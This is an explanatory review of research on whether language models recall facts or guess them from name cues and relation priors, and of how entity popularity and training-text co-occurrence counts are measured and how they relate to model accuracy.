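# Entity popularity and training-text co-occurrence as evidence of recall or guessing in language models

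## What separates recalling a fact from guessing it?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Given the words "Astrid Lindgren was born in", it may well continue correctly with "Sweden". It may have learned the birthplace of Lindgren, who wrote the Pippi Longstocking books, from its training text. Or it may never have learned this fact, and predicted "Sweden" because people with Swedish-looking names tend to come from Sweden. An accuracy score counts the answer as correct in either case. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce a way of sorting model predictions into four types.

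One can try to distinguish recall from guessing by considering what the model had a chance to learn. Entity popularity is the amount of attention or text that a person, place or thing receives, and researchers often estimate it from Wikipedia page views. The co-occurrence count is more specific to the fact, because it is the number of training documents, passages or sentences that contain both the subject of the question and the answer.

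### How a model comes by its facts

A model learns most of what it knows about the world in pretraining, the long first stage in which it is trained on an enormous amount of text and its parameters (the numbers that make up the model) are adjusted to better predict the next word. BERT, the 2018 Google model used in much of the early work in this area, was trained to predict blanked-out words instead, but it learns facts in the same way. Neither kind of model is given a list of facts. If "Florence" often follows "Dante was born in", parameters that make "Florence" likely there lower the prediction error, and the model ends up with something that works like knowledge of the fact.

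The obvious way to check is to ask the model a question without giving it documents or a search engine to look up the answer. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) named this closed-book question answering. "In what city was the poet Dante born?" is a closed-book question if the model receives only those words. The question is based on a fact triple, which is a fact written as subject, relation and object (Dante, born in, Florence).

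Dante's birthplace appears throughout the training text, while a minor regional painter's might appear in one document out of millions. Such rarely mentioned facts and entities make up the long tail. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* by counting the documents relevant to each question.

Treating a model as a store of facts became popular with a test called LAMA. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, took fact triples, most of them from the database Wikidata, turned each into a sentence with a gap ("Dante was born in ___") and checked whether the model ranked the right word first. By their definition, a model knows a fact if it fills the gap correctly. On the largest part of the test, about 34,000 facts across 41 relations, the larger version of BERT averaged 32.3%.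 A baseline that gave the same answer to every question about a relation got 22.0%. (The baseline took its answers from the test set, so 22.0% is the most this strategy can score.) The scores are now out of date, but *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) lists many later studies that use the same definition.

### Name cues and relation priors

A model can do fairly well on such a test without knowing the facts, because the questions contain clues to the answers. One kind of clue is the name cue, which is information in the subject's name that makes an answer likely. Sometimes the name contains the answer, as when the question is who makes the Apple Watch. More often it only hints at the answer, and a model may make Kye Ji-Su a citizen of South Korea because the name looks Korean. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, compare this to a quiz in which a contestant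 has to name actors' native languages. The contestant impresses by answering "French" for Jean Marais, but then answers "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. The second answer suggests that the first may also have been a guess based on the name.

BERT behaved just like the contestant. It gave French for Marais, Italian for Ceccaldi, Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane. All five were French-speaking actors, so it got one out of five, and that one was the man called Jean. (The five are illustrations, not a sample; to measure the effect, Poerner and colleagues took the easily guessed names out of LAMA.)

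Current models are much larger than BERT and were trained on text about far more people, but they are also good at inferring things from names. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) describes a system that predicts nationality from a name alone by having a language model list famous people who share the name, then taking a vote over their nationalities. Similarly, a person who sees the name Tanaka might think of the politician Kakuei Tanaka and guess Japan. This somewhat blurs the boundary between recall and guessing, since the guess about an unknown Tanaka rests on recalled facts about other Tanakas.

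A model can also guess from a relation prior, meaning the answers it favours for a kind of question whatever the subject (some papers call this prompt bias). Asked where Adam Doe was born, a model may answer London simply because "was born in" and "London" often appear together in its training text. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, tested BERT for this by blanking out the subject along with the answer. For more than half of the relations, the distribution of BERT's answers without a subject had a correlation above 0.6 with the distribution of its answers when the subject was included.

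Cao and colleagues also built a counterpart to LAMA in which every possible answer to a relation came up equally often. BERT's answers barely changed. It still gave its most frequent answer to 27% of the questions on average, although the most common correct answer now covered under 2%. Its score fell from 30.4% to 16.5%, perhaps partly because a balanced test has to ask about more obscure places, which BERT had probably read less about. Still, their term for the behaviour, "guided guessing", seems fair, because the wording of the question suggests a handful of answers and the subject has some influence on which one BERT chooses.

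### What recall and guessing predict

Recall means that the model produces an answer because it learned that fact about that subject. A cue-based guess is an answer that the model infers from the subject's name, the question's wording or typical answers, without drawing on that fact. Such a guess can be sensible and correct, as the one about Lindgren is.

Most philosophers don't count lucky guesses as knowledge, though they disagree about why. Fierro and colleagues cite Crispin Sartwell, who holds that a guess isn't a belief because a belief must cohere with other beliefs, and Robert Nozick, who holds that a guess lacks justification. Coherence and justification are both hard to check in a model, but researchers can alter the question or the training text and see whether the answer changes.

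If the model recalls Lindgren's birthplace, "Astrid Lindgren is originally from" should produce Sweden as well. An answer that comes from the relation prior should be more likely to change with the wording, because different wordings make different answers likely. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues collected 328 wordings for 38 relations in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021). The larger BERT gave the right answer for 48.1% of facts in the standard wording, but for only 29.5% was it right in every wording. These scores run higher than LAMA's because the model chose from a short list of possible answers.

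However, consistent answers don't prove recall. In the same experiment, a baseline that always gave the most common answer was perfectly consistent, but right 23.1% of the time. A guess based on the name also stays the same when the question is reworded, since the name is still there. And a model whose answer changes with rewording may have learned the fact but be able to recall it only when asked in certain ways.

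Changing the name tests the name cue directly. Suppose the question is about an invented woman with an equally Swedish name. A model that guesses from names should still answer Sweden. A model that relies on recall has nothing to recall about her, but it will often guess, and so it may also answer Sweden. If the answer stays the same after the swap, the name was enough to produce it, but the model may not have needed the name in Lindgren's case. The result is clearer if the answer changes, because something more specific to Lindgren must have contributed to the original answer.

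Invented names have become a common control. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) uses them because names carry cultural signals that can affect an answer independently of the facts. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) compares the names of public figures with matched invented names. It found that the three models it tested reliably took slightly misspelt names for the real person, so changing a letter or two isn't enough to create an invented name.

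The most direct test is to remove the supporting text and train the model again. Without the documents on Lindgren's birthplace, recall should fail. A guess from her name should survive, because everyone else with a Swedish name is still in the text. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) turns the idea into a formula for a training example $x$:

$$\text{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[M(A(S),x)]-\mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\,[M(A(S'),x)]$$

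$A(S)$ is the model trained on the data $S$, and $M$ measures how well that model does on $x$. The first term averages $M$ over training sets that contain $x$, and the second averages it over training sets that don't. If the difference is near zero, the models did about as well without $x$ as with it, so they didn't need to train on $x$ to get right what they did.

Retraining takes a lot of compute. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) needed fifty extra training runs to score fifty text sequences on one very small model. Their shortcut compares the probability of a continuation after its real opening with its average probability after openings drawn at random from the training data. This accounts for continuations that are likely in any context. For example, "John Doe" may be likely after "The murder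 was committed by" only because it is a common name. On the largest LLaMA and OPT models they tried, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that older methods would have labelled as memorised failed this check. The check wouldn't help with Lindgren, though, because a Swedish name should make "Sweden" much more likely than a random opening does, whether or not the model learned anything about the person.

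Kandpal and colleagues deleted documents that contained both a question's main entity and its answer, then trained a new model, and accuracy on those questions fell. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced most of the names in the training text with placeholders, and closed-book accuracy nearly collapsed. But they also put placeholders in the questions, so the model lost the name cues as well as the facts, and we can't tell from the drop how much of an ordinary model's accuracy comes from recall.

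### Answers inferred from other facts

Some right answers fit neither definition. Suppose a model's training text states that Lindgren came from the town of Vimmerby and that Vimmerby is in Sweden, but no document in it mentions Lindgren and Sweden together. If the model answers "Sweden", it has neither recalled the fact nor guessed it from her name.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, further trained five models on facts about invented people. The training data included the city where each person lived and, for a fifth of them, the language they spoke. When tested on the languages of the rest, three of the models ranked the right language first essentially every time, and the other two came close. Unfortunately, the models also extended patterns with no real connection behind them, such as a pairing of people's countries with programming languages, to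 new people, though less reliably.

Like recalled answers, inferred answers depend on something the model learned about the subject, so replacing the subject's name with a new one removes their basis. But like guesses, they don't change if every sentence that states the answer is deleted from the training text. In the Lindgren example, the answer depends on the sentence about Vimmerby, which a count of how often Lindgren and Sweden appear together would miss.

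### Exposure as evidence

Hardly anyone can retrain a large model for every question of interest. Counting how often a fact appears in the training text takes less compute, and the count is evidence about whether the model could be recalling the fact, because a model cannot recall what was not in its training text. If no training document gives a certain author's birthplace, a right answer came from something other than recall, but if thousands of documents give it, recall is at least possible.

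Exposure to a fact in training is only evidence of recall, because a model may train on a text without learning what is in it. One part of LAMA consists of about 5,500 facts on births and deaths, each with a supporting Wikipedia passage. BERT's training on Wikipedia very likely included those passages, but the larger version still got only 10.5% right. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) fits a single curve to 16 models from four families and finds that recall of scholarly references improves with model size and the amount of training text on the topic. At the bottom of the curve, the models produce fabrications that follow a template. Size and amount of training text together account for only about 60% of the variation.

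A right answer about a much-discussed person may still be a guess, and a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model failed to learn the fact. According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), a model can give the correct answer a low probability, which further training can raise without adding new knowledge.

A right answer about a person who rarely appears in the training text is no sign that the model learned anything about them, because guesses are often right when the cues are good. But a count of zero doesn't quite prove that the model guessed. It may have worked the answer out from other facts, or the text may have given the fact without the name. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the birthplace of the 44th President of the world's most powerful country. The sentence is about Barack Obama, but a search for his name would not find it.

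The amount of training text about Lindgren is weak evidence of whether a model recalls or guesses where she came from. She is famous, so a large model's training text almost certainly included the fact, but her name also suggests Sweden, and the model may be using both. Daniel Ceccaldi is a more useful case. His name suggests Italian, so a model that answers "French" must have some basis other than his name, unless French is its default answer. The amount of training text about him then helps show whether the model recalled the fact.

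## How are popularity and co-occurrence counted, and how reliable are the counts?

Most of the work in counting the documents that connect two entities, such as Dante and Florence, goes into deciding what should qualify as a mention. Many documents about Dante don't use his full name, but searching for "Dante" alone would also return documents that mention other people with that name. A model's training text can also run to hundreds of gigabytes, which makes it harder to search.

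### From Dante and Florence to a count

One example question is "In what city was the poet Dante born?", with Florence, City of Florence and Italy as accepted answers. Kandpal and colleagues first ran an entity linker over the training text. An entity linker finds names in a text and matches each one to an entry in a database, so "Dante" in one sentence and "Alighieri" in another should both be matched to Dante_Alighieri. For every entity, they stored a list of the documents that mention it. They did this for five collections of text totaling 2.1 terabytes, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

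Then they joined each question to its accepted answers, which made the linking more accurate, and ran the linker over the combined text. If the answers contained several entities, they kept the one that came up most often among the answers. The answers to the Dante question contain Florence and Italy, and Florence comes up more often. If the question contained several entities, they kept the one that shares the most documents with the answer entity, which is Dante in this example.

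The last step compares the two lists. If $D_{\text{Dante}}$ is the set of documents that mention Dante and $D_{\text{Florence}}$ the set that mention Florence, the count is the size of their overlap:

$$c=|D_{\text{Dante}}\cap D_{\text{Florence}}|$$

Kandpal and colleagues call the documents in the overlap relevant documents.

The rule for choosing the question entity raises the count because it always picks the entity with the largest overlap. This is harmless for Dante, but another example asks which New York building, the tallest brick building in the world in 1930, was designed by the architect William Van Alen. If the linker marks New York as an entity in that question, the rule will probably pick it over the architect, because far more documents mention the Chrysler Building with New York than with Van Alen. The count would then be weak evidence of whether the model had a chance to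 learn who designed the building.

### Do the documents state the fact?

A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. To measure how often this happens, Kandpal and colleagues drew 300 question-answer pairs from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and read one randomly chosen document counted as relevant to each pair. They found that 33% of the documents had enough information to answer the question. Another 27% had some useful information but not enough, such as a document that names the Chrysler Building's architect without mentioning that the building was the tallest made of brick. The remaining 40% had no information that helped answer the question.

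A count of 300 therefore stands for perhaps 100 documents from which a reader could get the answer. This hardly matters when comparing a question with ten relevant documents to one with ten thousand, but it matters a good deal when counts are very low. If a question has a single relevant document, there is about a two-in-three chance that the document doesn't contain the answer. Even this estimate is uncertain for rare facts, because most TriviaQA questions are about things with between a hundred and a hundred thousand relevant documents, and the sample probably contained few rare ones. The researchers also read only documents that their pipeline had found, so the check doesn't measure how many relevant documents the pipeline missed.

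They also compared the counts from the five collections with one another using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two collections put the questions in the same order, from least to most covered, and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. All the values below 0.94 involved Wikipedia, and the other four collections agreed very closely.

This partly justifies using one collection as a stand-in for another. Kandpal and colleagues did so for GPT-3, whose training data OpenAI hasn't published. They took the counts from OpenWebText, a public collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, and scaled them up to the size of GPT-3's training set. (They put the GPT-3 results in an appendix because of the uncertainty.)

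However, the counts span several orders of magnitude, so two collections can agree closely on the overall order and still differ on which questions have no relevant documents and which have five. The same linker processed every collection. If it linked a name to the wrong person in one collection, it probably did so in the others, and these shared mistakes raise the correlation. Counts from a stand-in corpus are good evidence that one fact is more common than another, but much weaker evidence that a particular fact was missing from a model's training data.

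### Documents, passages and sentences

In a document count, a history of Italy that mentions Dante in its second chapter and Florence in its ninth adds one co-occurrence, the same as a short biography that gives his birthplace. Counting in smaller units removes many of these accidental pairings. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) counted a fact as present in a sentence of English Wikipedia whenever the sentence contained both its subject and its object. They ignored capitalization, accepted known aliases and reduced words to their dictionary forms so that small differences in grammar wouldn't prevent a match. In one of their examples, a sentence that describes the Boeing 747 as an airliner made by Boeing Commercial Airplanes counts towards the fact that Boeing manufactures the 747.

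But a sentence about Boeing staff posing in front of a 747 would count too, even though it doesn't say that Boeing makes the plane. Sentence counts also miss many statements of a fact. "Dante Alighieri was a poet. He was born in Florence" gives Dante's birthplace, but neither sentence contains both names. A document count would include this example.

Passages fall between the two. During training, a model processes text in separate chunks. If Dante and Florence appear in the same chunk, the model can use one to predict the other, but it can't do so directly when they appear in different chunks of the same book. This makes the chunk a natural unit for measuring exposure, although two names in a long chunk may have nothing to do with each other.

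These counts only approximate how many times the fact appeared during training. A document counts once even if it gives Dante's birthplace five times. Some models also train on the same text repeatedly, so six passes over ten chunks give sixty exposures.

### Searching for words

Searching for an entity's name as a string of characters is the way to find it that takes the least computation, and software can now do this over trillions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses an index built on a suffix array. The index works as if someone had copied out the corpus from every position to the end, then sorted the copies alphabetically. Every copy that begins with "Dante Alighieri" would sit in one unbroken block, so the program can count the name by finding where the block starts and ends. It only has to store the sorted list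 of starting positions, not the copies themselves.

The index takes up seven bytes per token, and counting a phrase of any length takes under 20 milliseconds on average. Liu and colleagues indexed four public collections totaling about five trillion tokens. Indexing one of them, which has 1.4 trillion tokens, took two days on one machine with 128 processors. Entity linking took Kandpal and colleagues over ten times as long on a machine of similar size, probably for less text.

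A count of this kind gives the exact number of times a string appears, so a search for "Dante Alighieri" misses mentions of him as "Dante", "the poet" or "Alighieri, Dante". Searching for "Dante" alone finds more mentions of the poet but also counts other people named Dante.

Counting a pair requires searching for two names at once, and infini-gram also allows queries that combine several strings. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, used such queries to train models to answer factual questions, rewarding them for sentences whose subject and object often occur together in Wikipedia. Their system splits both names into separate words and looks for places where all the words occur within a limit of 1,000 tokens. This handles some variation in how people write names, but it can also produce false matches. For instance, a query for Jean Marais and French would match a passage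 about someone called Jean who runs a French restaurant in the Marais district of Paris. Fan and colleagues point out that the result isn't a document count, so their numbers aren't directly comparable with Kandpal's.

### Searching for entities

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough attempt to count entities. They labelled every passage of English Wikipedia with the entities it mentions, then trained models on the same text.

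Gottesman and colleagues use the example of the article on Josh Allen, who plays for the Buffalo Bills, an American football team. "Buffalo" means the team in one sentence and the city in another, while "the team" refers to the Bills without naming them. To identify what each mention refers to, they combined three sources. Wikipedia's links are the most reliable, because human editors added them, but editors usually link only the first mention in an article. An entity linker finds later mentions by name, and a coreference program groups expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "the Bills", "the team" and "their". Each mention gets a Wikidata identifier and confidence scores for the match.

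The programs processed each whole article before the researchers cut it into chunks, so a later chunk that mentions only "Allen" is still linked to Josh Allen. The programs found about 400 million mentions of 7.3 million entities in 10.5 million chunks. The models trained on the plain text without the labels.

Gottesman and colleagues then compared searches by identifier with searches by string for 1,000 entities, ranging from rarely to frequently linked. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, read up to 100 of the chunks that each method found for an entity and decide whether they mentioned it. The identifier search found more correct chunks for 66.3% to 80.4% of the entities, depending on the string search it was compared with. As the searches went deeper into their results, at least 97% of the chunks found by identifier were still correct. The share fell to 84% for a case-sensitive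 search on the entity's main name, and to 27% for a case-insensitive search that also included aliases.

Adding aliases made the counts worse on this test, which is a bit surprising because it is the usual remedy for a count that is too low. The extra names brought in noise by matching text about other things. For example, Wikidata's aliases for Buffalo, New York include "City of Light", but most people who write about the City of Light mean Paris.

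Identifier search also worked better for less common entities. For 40% of entities in the middle range of frequency, it found at least 20 more correct chunks than the best string search. String searches sometimes found nothing for entities in this range, even though Wikipedia mentioned them.

The string searches in this comparison only imitate infini-gram and a similar tool called WIMBD. The test looked up one entity at a time, but a co-occurrence count needs two, so errors compound. If each identification is right 97% of the time and the errors are independent, both are right about 94% of the time. Wikipedia is also unusually easy to label because its pages, unlike ordinary web pages, come with links to a database of entities, though the entity linker did reasonably well without those links.

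Gottesman and colleagues also checked 112 mentions by hand and found three errors. In one, the linker, with a confidence of 0.96, mistook a piece by the composer Massimo Di Gesu for an Ingmar Bergman film with the same Swedish title. Like Kandpal's check, this one covered only mentions that the search had found.

| Source | What it counts | How it matches names | Where it searches |
|---|---|---|---|
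| Kandpal and colleagues | Documents | Entity identifiers | Five collections, in English or mostly English |
| Gottesman and colleagues | Chunks | Entity identifiers, including pronouns and descriptions | English Wikipedia |
| Christoph and colleagues | Sentences | Names and aliases | English Wikipedia |
| Fan and colleagues | Matches within 1,000 tokens | Separate words from both names | A Wikipedia snapshot |

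### Models with a known reading list

The LMEnt models are useful because they were trained only on Wikipedia, so all their training text is known. The twelve models have 170 million to 1 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and were trained for one to six passes through the corpus. Gottesman and colleagues tested them on PopQA, a set of questions about subjects that range from obscure to famous.

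The models scored at most 7.4% on all questions and 66% on questions whose subject and answer frequently appear together. Pythia-1.4B, an older open model trained on vastly more text, scored 8.7% and 67%. SmolLM2-1.7B, a stronger small model, scored 14.9% and 73%. The overall scores are low because most of PopQA is about rare facts. Gottesman and colleagues attribute the gap between their models and the stronger ones mostly to a failure to recall such facts. Better guessing may also explain some of the gap, since a model trained on more text should be better at guessing answers from names.

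Larger LMEnt models did better on questions whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 chunks, but size made little difference for pairs that appeared together in between 1 and 100.

The researchers also found signs that whether a model knows a fact depends on more than how often the fact appears in training. They tested the largest model every 20,000 training steps and grouped facts by how often they had appeared in the training data since the previous test. The model learned 8% of the facts that had appeared only one to ten times and lost 5.2% of those that had appeared more than a thousand times. But the researchers counted a fact as learned if the model answered at least one question about it correctly, so some of these gains and losses may be changes in the model's guesses.

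Counting a pronoun the same as a full name may also overstate how much the model had to learn from. Among pairs that appeared together more than a thousand times, the model tended to be right about those that the text more often mentioned by name, rather than as "he" or "the city". The difference was small for less frequent pairs, and there was none for the rarest, which the text always named. These results don't show that explicit names cause better learning.

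Besides accuracy, co-occurrence counts predict how likely a model is to repeat a false answer from its prompt. Given the prompt "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is", a model may answer "Rome" or "Paris". The LMEnt model was most likely to repeat the false answer when the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together in training. The counts therefore seem to track how strongly the model associates the two, and not only how easy the question is.

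### Wikipedia page views

Page views are much easier to get than any of these counts. They require no access to the training text, so researchers can use them even for models whose developers keep the data secret. PopQA includes page views for each question's subject.

Page views measure how often people open the subject's Wikipedia page. This should be related to how much training text there is about the subject, because people tend to write about what others look up. But the relationship is loose. For example, a new film about a little-known painter may send thousands of readers to the painter's page without adding to the text that a model has already trained on.

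The bigger problem is that page views are counted per subject, so every fact about a subject gets the same figure. Dante's figure is the same for his birthplace and his wife's name, although far more documents mention Dante with Florence than with Gemma Donati. A model's training text could include a great deal about a popular subject but not the fact in question.

Gottesman and colleagues compared five measures as predictors of their largest model's accuracy on PopQA: the page views of the subject and of the answer, and the numbers of chunks that mention the subject, the answer, and both together. The number of chunks that mention both had the strongest relationship with accuracy. The pattern was the same for Pythia-1.4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo-2-1B, which trained on much broader collections. This matters because the counts came from the Wikipedia text that Gottesman and colleagues' model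 trained on, which could have given them an advantage over page views. For the other three models, the Wikipedia counts were also only a proxy, but they still predicted accuracy better than page views did.

### Errors that depend on the entity

Many counting errors depend on who or what the question is about, so they may not cancel out over thousands of questions the way random errors mostly would.

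Counts can miss text in other languages, for example. BLOOM, one of the model families that Kandpal and colleagues studied, was trained on text in many languages, but they counted only the English part. An Italian page with the sentence "Dante nacque a Firenze" ("Dante was born in Florence") gave the model a chance to learn the fact without adding to the count. The undercount is probably worst for people who seldom appear in English text, and these people also look rarest in an English count. Kandpal and colleagues left open whether BLOOM can use facts from Italian text to answer in English.

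Shared names can make counts too high or too low. If two people have the same name, a string search counts documents about either one for both, so an obscure person can look famous. An entity linker may instead assign every mention to the better-known person, leaving the other with a count of zero. Paraphrase is hard for every method. If a text calls Florence "the city on the Arno where the Medici ruled", even a coreference program can only resolve the phrase if the text names Florence nearby.

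The counts described here also leave out the selected documents and example answers that developers usually train a model on after pretraining.

### What does a count of zero mean?

These errors matter most when the count is zero, because a correct answer then looks like a guess. Kandpal and colleagues excluded questions for which they found no relevant documents, because they thought the linker had probably failed. They were probably often right. People write trivia questions about things they have read somewhere, so at least one document in hundreds of gigabytes probably mentions both entities.

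Leaving out dubious cases was sensible for their purpose of relating accuracy to exposure, but it removes the questions that are most useful for measuring guessing. It also combines two situations. Either the linker can't find an entity in the question or the answer, so there is nothing to count, or it finds both but no document contains them together. Fan and colleagues separate these by giving no count to a sentence without a usable pair of entities, and a count of zero when the search works but finds nothing.

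To test how informative these zeros are, they also judged by hand whether 700 sentences written by Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in answer to questions were true. Of the sentences with a count of zero, 24% were true, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more. A zero can help identify an invented answer. For example, a model gave the ZIP code of Ronkonkoma, New York, as 11777 instead of 11779, and the search found no match for the pair.

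But about a quarter of the sentences with no match were still true. The model may have guessed well, or it may have learned the facts from other text, since Wikipedia is only a small part of what Llama trained on. The search may also have missed facts that Wikipedia states in different words. Fan and colleagues' system checks only the first usable pair of entities in a sentence, which may not be the pair that makes the sentence true.

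Christoph and colleagues kept their zeros too, and in their case the search covered all the text that the models had trained on. They trained eight small models on the same Wikipedia text and fitted a curve for the probability that a model $m$ answers correctly about a fact with count $x$:

$$F(x)=1-\left(L_0+\frac{x_0}{(1+x)^{\alpha_m}}\right)$$

Here $L_0$ is the share of errors that no amount of exposure would remove, and $\alpha_m$ describes how quickly the model improves as the count rises. The best fit had $L_0=0$ and $x_0=0.88$, so at a count of zero the curve predicts that the models would get about 12% of these facts right ($1-0.88=0.12$). On a larger version of the test, the figure was 8%. All eight models share this value, which comes from the fitted curve and was not measured separately for each model. The test is also multiple choice, so random guessing would account for some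 of the correct answers.

Christoph and colleagues suggest several reasons why the value is above zero. Their matching is crude and may have missed sentences that state the fact. The models may also have learned related facts that reveal the answer, or made educated guesses. The curve can't show which of these explanations apply.

A count of zero would be more convincing if a string search and an identifier search had both found nothing in all of the model's training data, in every language. None of these studies confirmed its zeros this way. The LMEnt models would suit this check because all their training data is in one labelled copy of English Wikipedia.

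## Does accuracy rise with the counts, and do the documents cause the rise?

Language models are more likely to answer a question correctly when more of their training documents mention both the question's entity and the answer. Kandpal and colleagues found this for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, then the largest open models with public training text. The largest BLOOM model (176 billion parameters) correctly answered 25% of TriviaQA questions with about ten such documents and more than 55% of those with about ten thousand.

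The model had more chances to learn the better-documented facts, which could explain why its accuracy rises with the counts. But those facts may also be easier to guess, because well-documented subjects often have well-known answers, which a model tends to favour anyway. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change the training text and retrain the model.

### Accuracy by number of relevant documents

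Kandpal and colleagues gave each model four example questions with answers before each test question, and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched a listed one. They grouped the questions by number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and averaged the accuracy within each group. Between 10 and 10,000 documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase.

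Larger models trained on the same documents were more accurate. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, which has 560 million parameters. The pattern was similar on Natural Questions, another standard set of factual questions.

For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. The researchers extended this line to estimate that a BLOOM model would need over $10^{18}$ parameters to match human accuracy on such questions. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure, $10^{15}$, for competitive accuracy. The $10^{18}$ estimate extends the line almost seven orders of magnitude past the largest model tested, so it is better evidence of how slowly BLOOM improved than of what later models can do.

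*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found the same dependence on frequency in OLMo, a more recent open model. It compares the logarithm of a fact's frequency with the probability that the model recalls the fact correctly, across several languages. After about 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the correlation was 0.93. Such a probability usually has to be estimated from many facts of similar frequency, so this correlation, too, probably describes group averages, and single facts may follow the trend much less closely.

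The number of documents that mention a question's entity also predicts accuracy, as does the number that mention its answer. These counts seem to predict accuracy because common entities appear more often alongside other entities. When Kandpal and colleagues looked only at questions whose two entities appear together in fewer than five documents, neither count correlated with accuracy. Familiarity with Dante or Florence alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough for a model to do well on a question about both.

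The result is also weak evidence against guessing. A model that often guessed typical answers should do better when the answer is a common entity, even if the pair is rare, and there was no sign of this. But the models got few of these questions right, which makes any pattern harder to see.

### Are rare questions just harder?

Kandpal and colleagues used human answers to Natural Questions to check whether questions about rare facts are harder for reasons unrelated to the training text. For each question that five people had answered, they marked one person's answer against the other four. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern.

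However, these people could read the Wikipedia text containing the answer. The comparison therefore shows that answers to rare questions are no harder to find in a text, and they may be easier to find, since articles on obscure subjects tend to be short. When the researchers gave GPT-Neo the right paragraph, its accuracy rose sharply, especially on rare questions. Like the people, it then did slightly worse on questions with more relevant documents.

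The comparison doesn't show that rare and common questions are equally easy to guess without the text. Suppose two questions ask where painters were born, and the famous painter was born in Paris and the obscure one in a village. Someone with both biographies could easily find both answers, but someone without them might guess "Paris" both times and be right about the famous painter. The models answered without the text, so guessing could still explain part of the rise in accuracy. Testing people without the text wouldn't separate guessing from recall either, because people also hear more about famous painters.

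### Popularity and the type of question

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found a similar relationship without counting documents. They built PopQA by sampling fact triples from Wikidata, turning each one into a question and looking up how popular the subject was on Wikipedia. They wanted to decide from the question alone whether a model could answer from its parameters or should look the answer up.

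For nearly all of PopQA's 16 relations, models were more accurate on more popular subjects. The correlation was strong, at least in the larger models, for relations such as author and director, on which overall accuracy was low. It was weaker for country and sport, on which accuracy was higher. Mallen and colleagues suggest that the models used surface clues for the easier relations. These could be name cues or relation priors.

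Guessing from a person's name should produce high accuracy that barely depends on popularity, because it doesn't require any text about that person. The title of an obscure film, by contrast, gives very little indication of who directed it. But some facts may also be easy to learn. An encyclopedia article about a tiny village will usually name the country in its first sentence, and a model might learn the country from that one article. So a weak relationship with popularity is a reason to suspect guessing in a relation, but it doesn't show how much guessing there was.

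### Counting sentences

Christoph and colleagues found an even larger gap between rare and frequent facts. They tested their eight small models on BEAR, a multiple-choice test of facts, and counted the Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the object of each fact. The models chose the right answer 26% to 33% of the time for facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences, and 79% to 89% of the time for more frequent facts.

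Larger models generally did better on the less frequent facts, but not on the frequent ones. The best score on the frequent facts came from a model with only 208 million parameters. Judging from the overall averages, only about 3% of the facts are in the frequent group, so the differences between models on that group may be noise.

The curve that the researchers fitted to these results underestimates accuracy on frequent facts. For the medium-sized model with the LLAMA design, it predicts about 62% accuracy at a count of 1,024 and 78% at 100,000, but the model's accuracy was 85% on facts with counts of 1,024 or more. Most facts in the test are rare, so they largely determine the curve's shape. The curve's estimate of 12% accuracy at a count of zero depends on the same formula, though the poor fit for frequent facts isn't a reason to reject that estimate.

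### Discounting common names

A raw count treats a hundred shared documents as equally informative for every pair. But if both names appear all over the training text, they will share many documents by chance. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, correct for this with a formula based on mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another:

$$I(s,o)=P(s,o)\,\log_2\frac{P(s,o)}{P(s)\,P(o)}$$

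$P(s)$ is the share of documents that mention the subject, $P(o)$ the share that mention the object, and $P(s,o)$ the share that mention both. If the two names were unrelated, $P(s,o)$ would be about $P(s)P(o)$, so the fraction compares how often they appear together with how often they would by chance.

In a collection of a million documents, two pairs of names might each share 100 documents, with the object of each pair appearing in 10,000. If the first pair's subject appears only in the 100 shared documents, chance alone would give one shared document, so the pair is 100 times as common as expected. If the second pair's subject appears in 5,000 documents, chance would give 50 shared documents, so that pair is only twice as common as expected. The formula gives the first pair a score 6.6 times as high as the second pair's, although their raw counts are the same.

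Jiang and colleagues then take the logarithm of $I$ and rescale it to run from 0 to 1, which they call MI. A second version adds the number of parameters in the model, $\Phi$:

$$\text{SMI}=\text{MI}^{\,1+1/\log_2\Phi}$$

For a model with 12 billion parameters, the exponent is about 1.03, so the second version is almost the same as the first.

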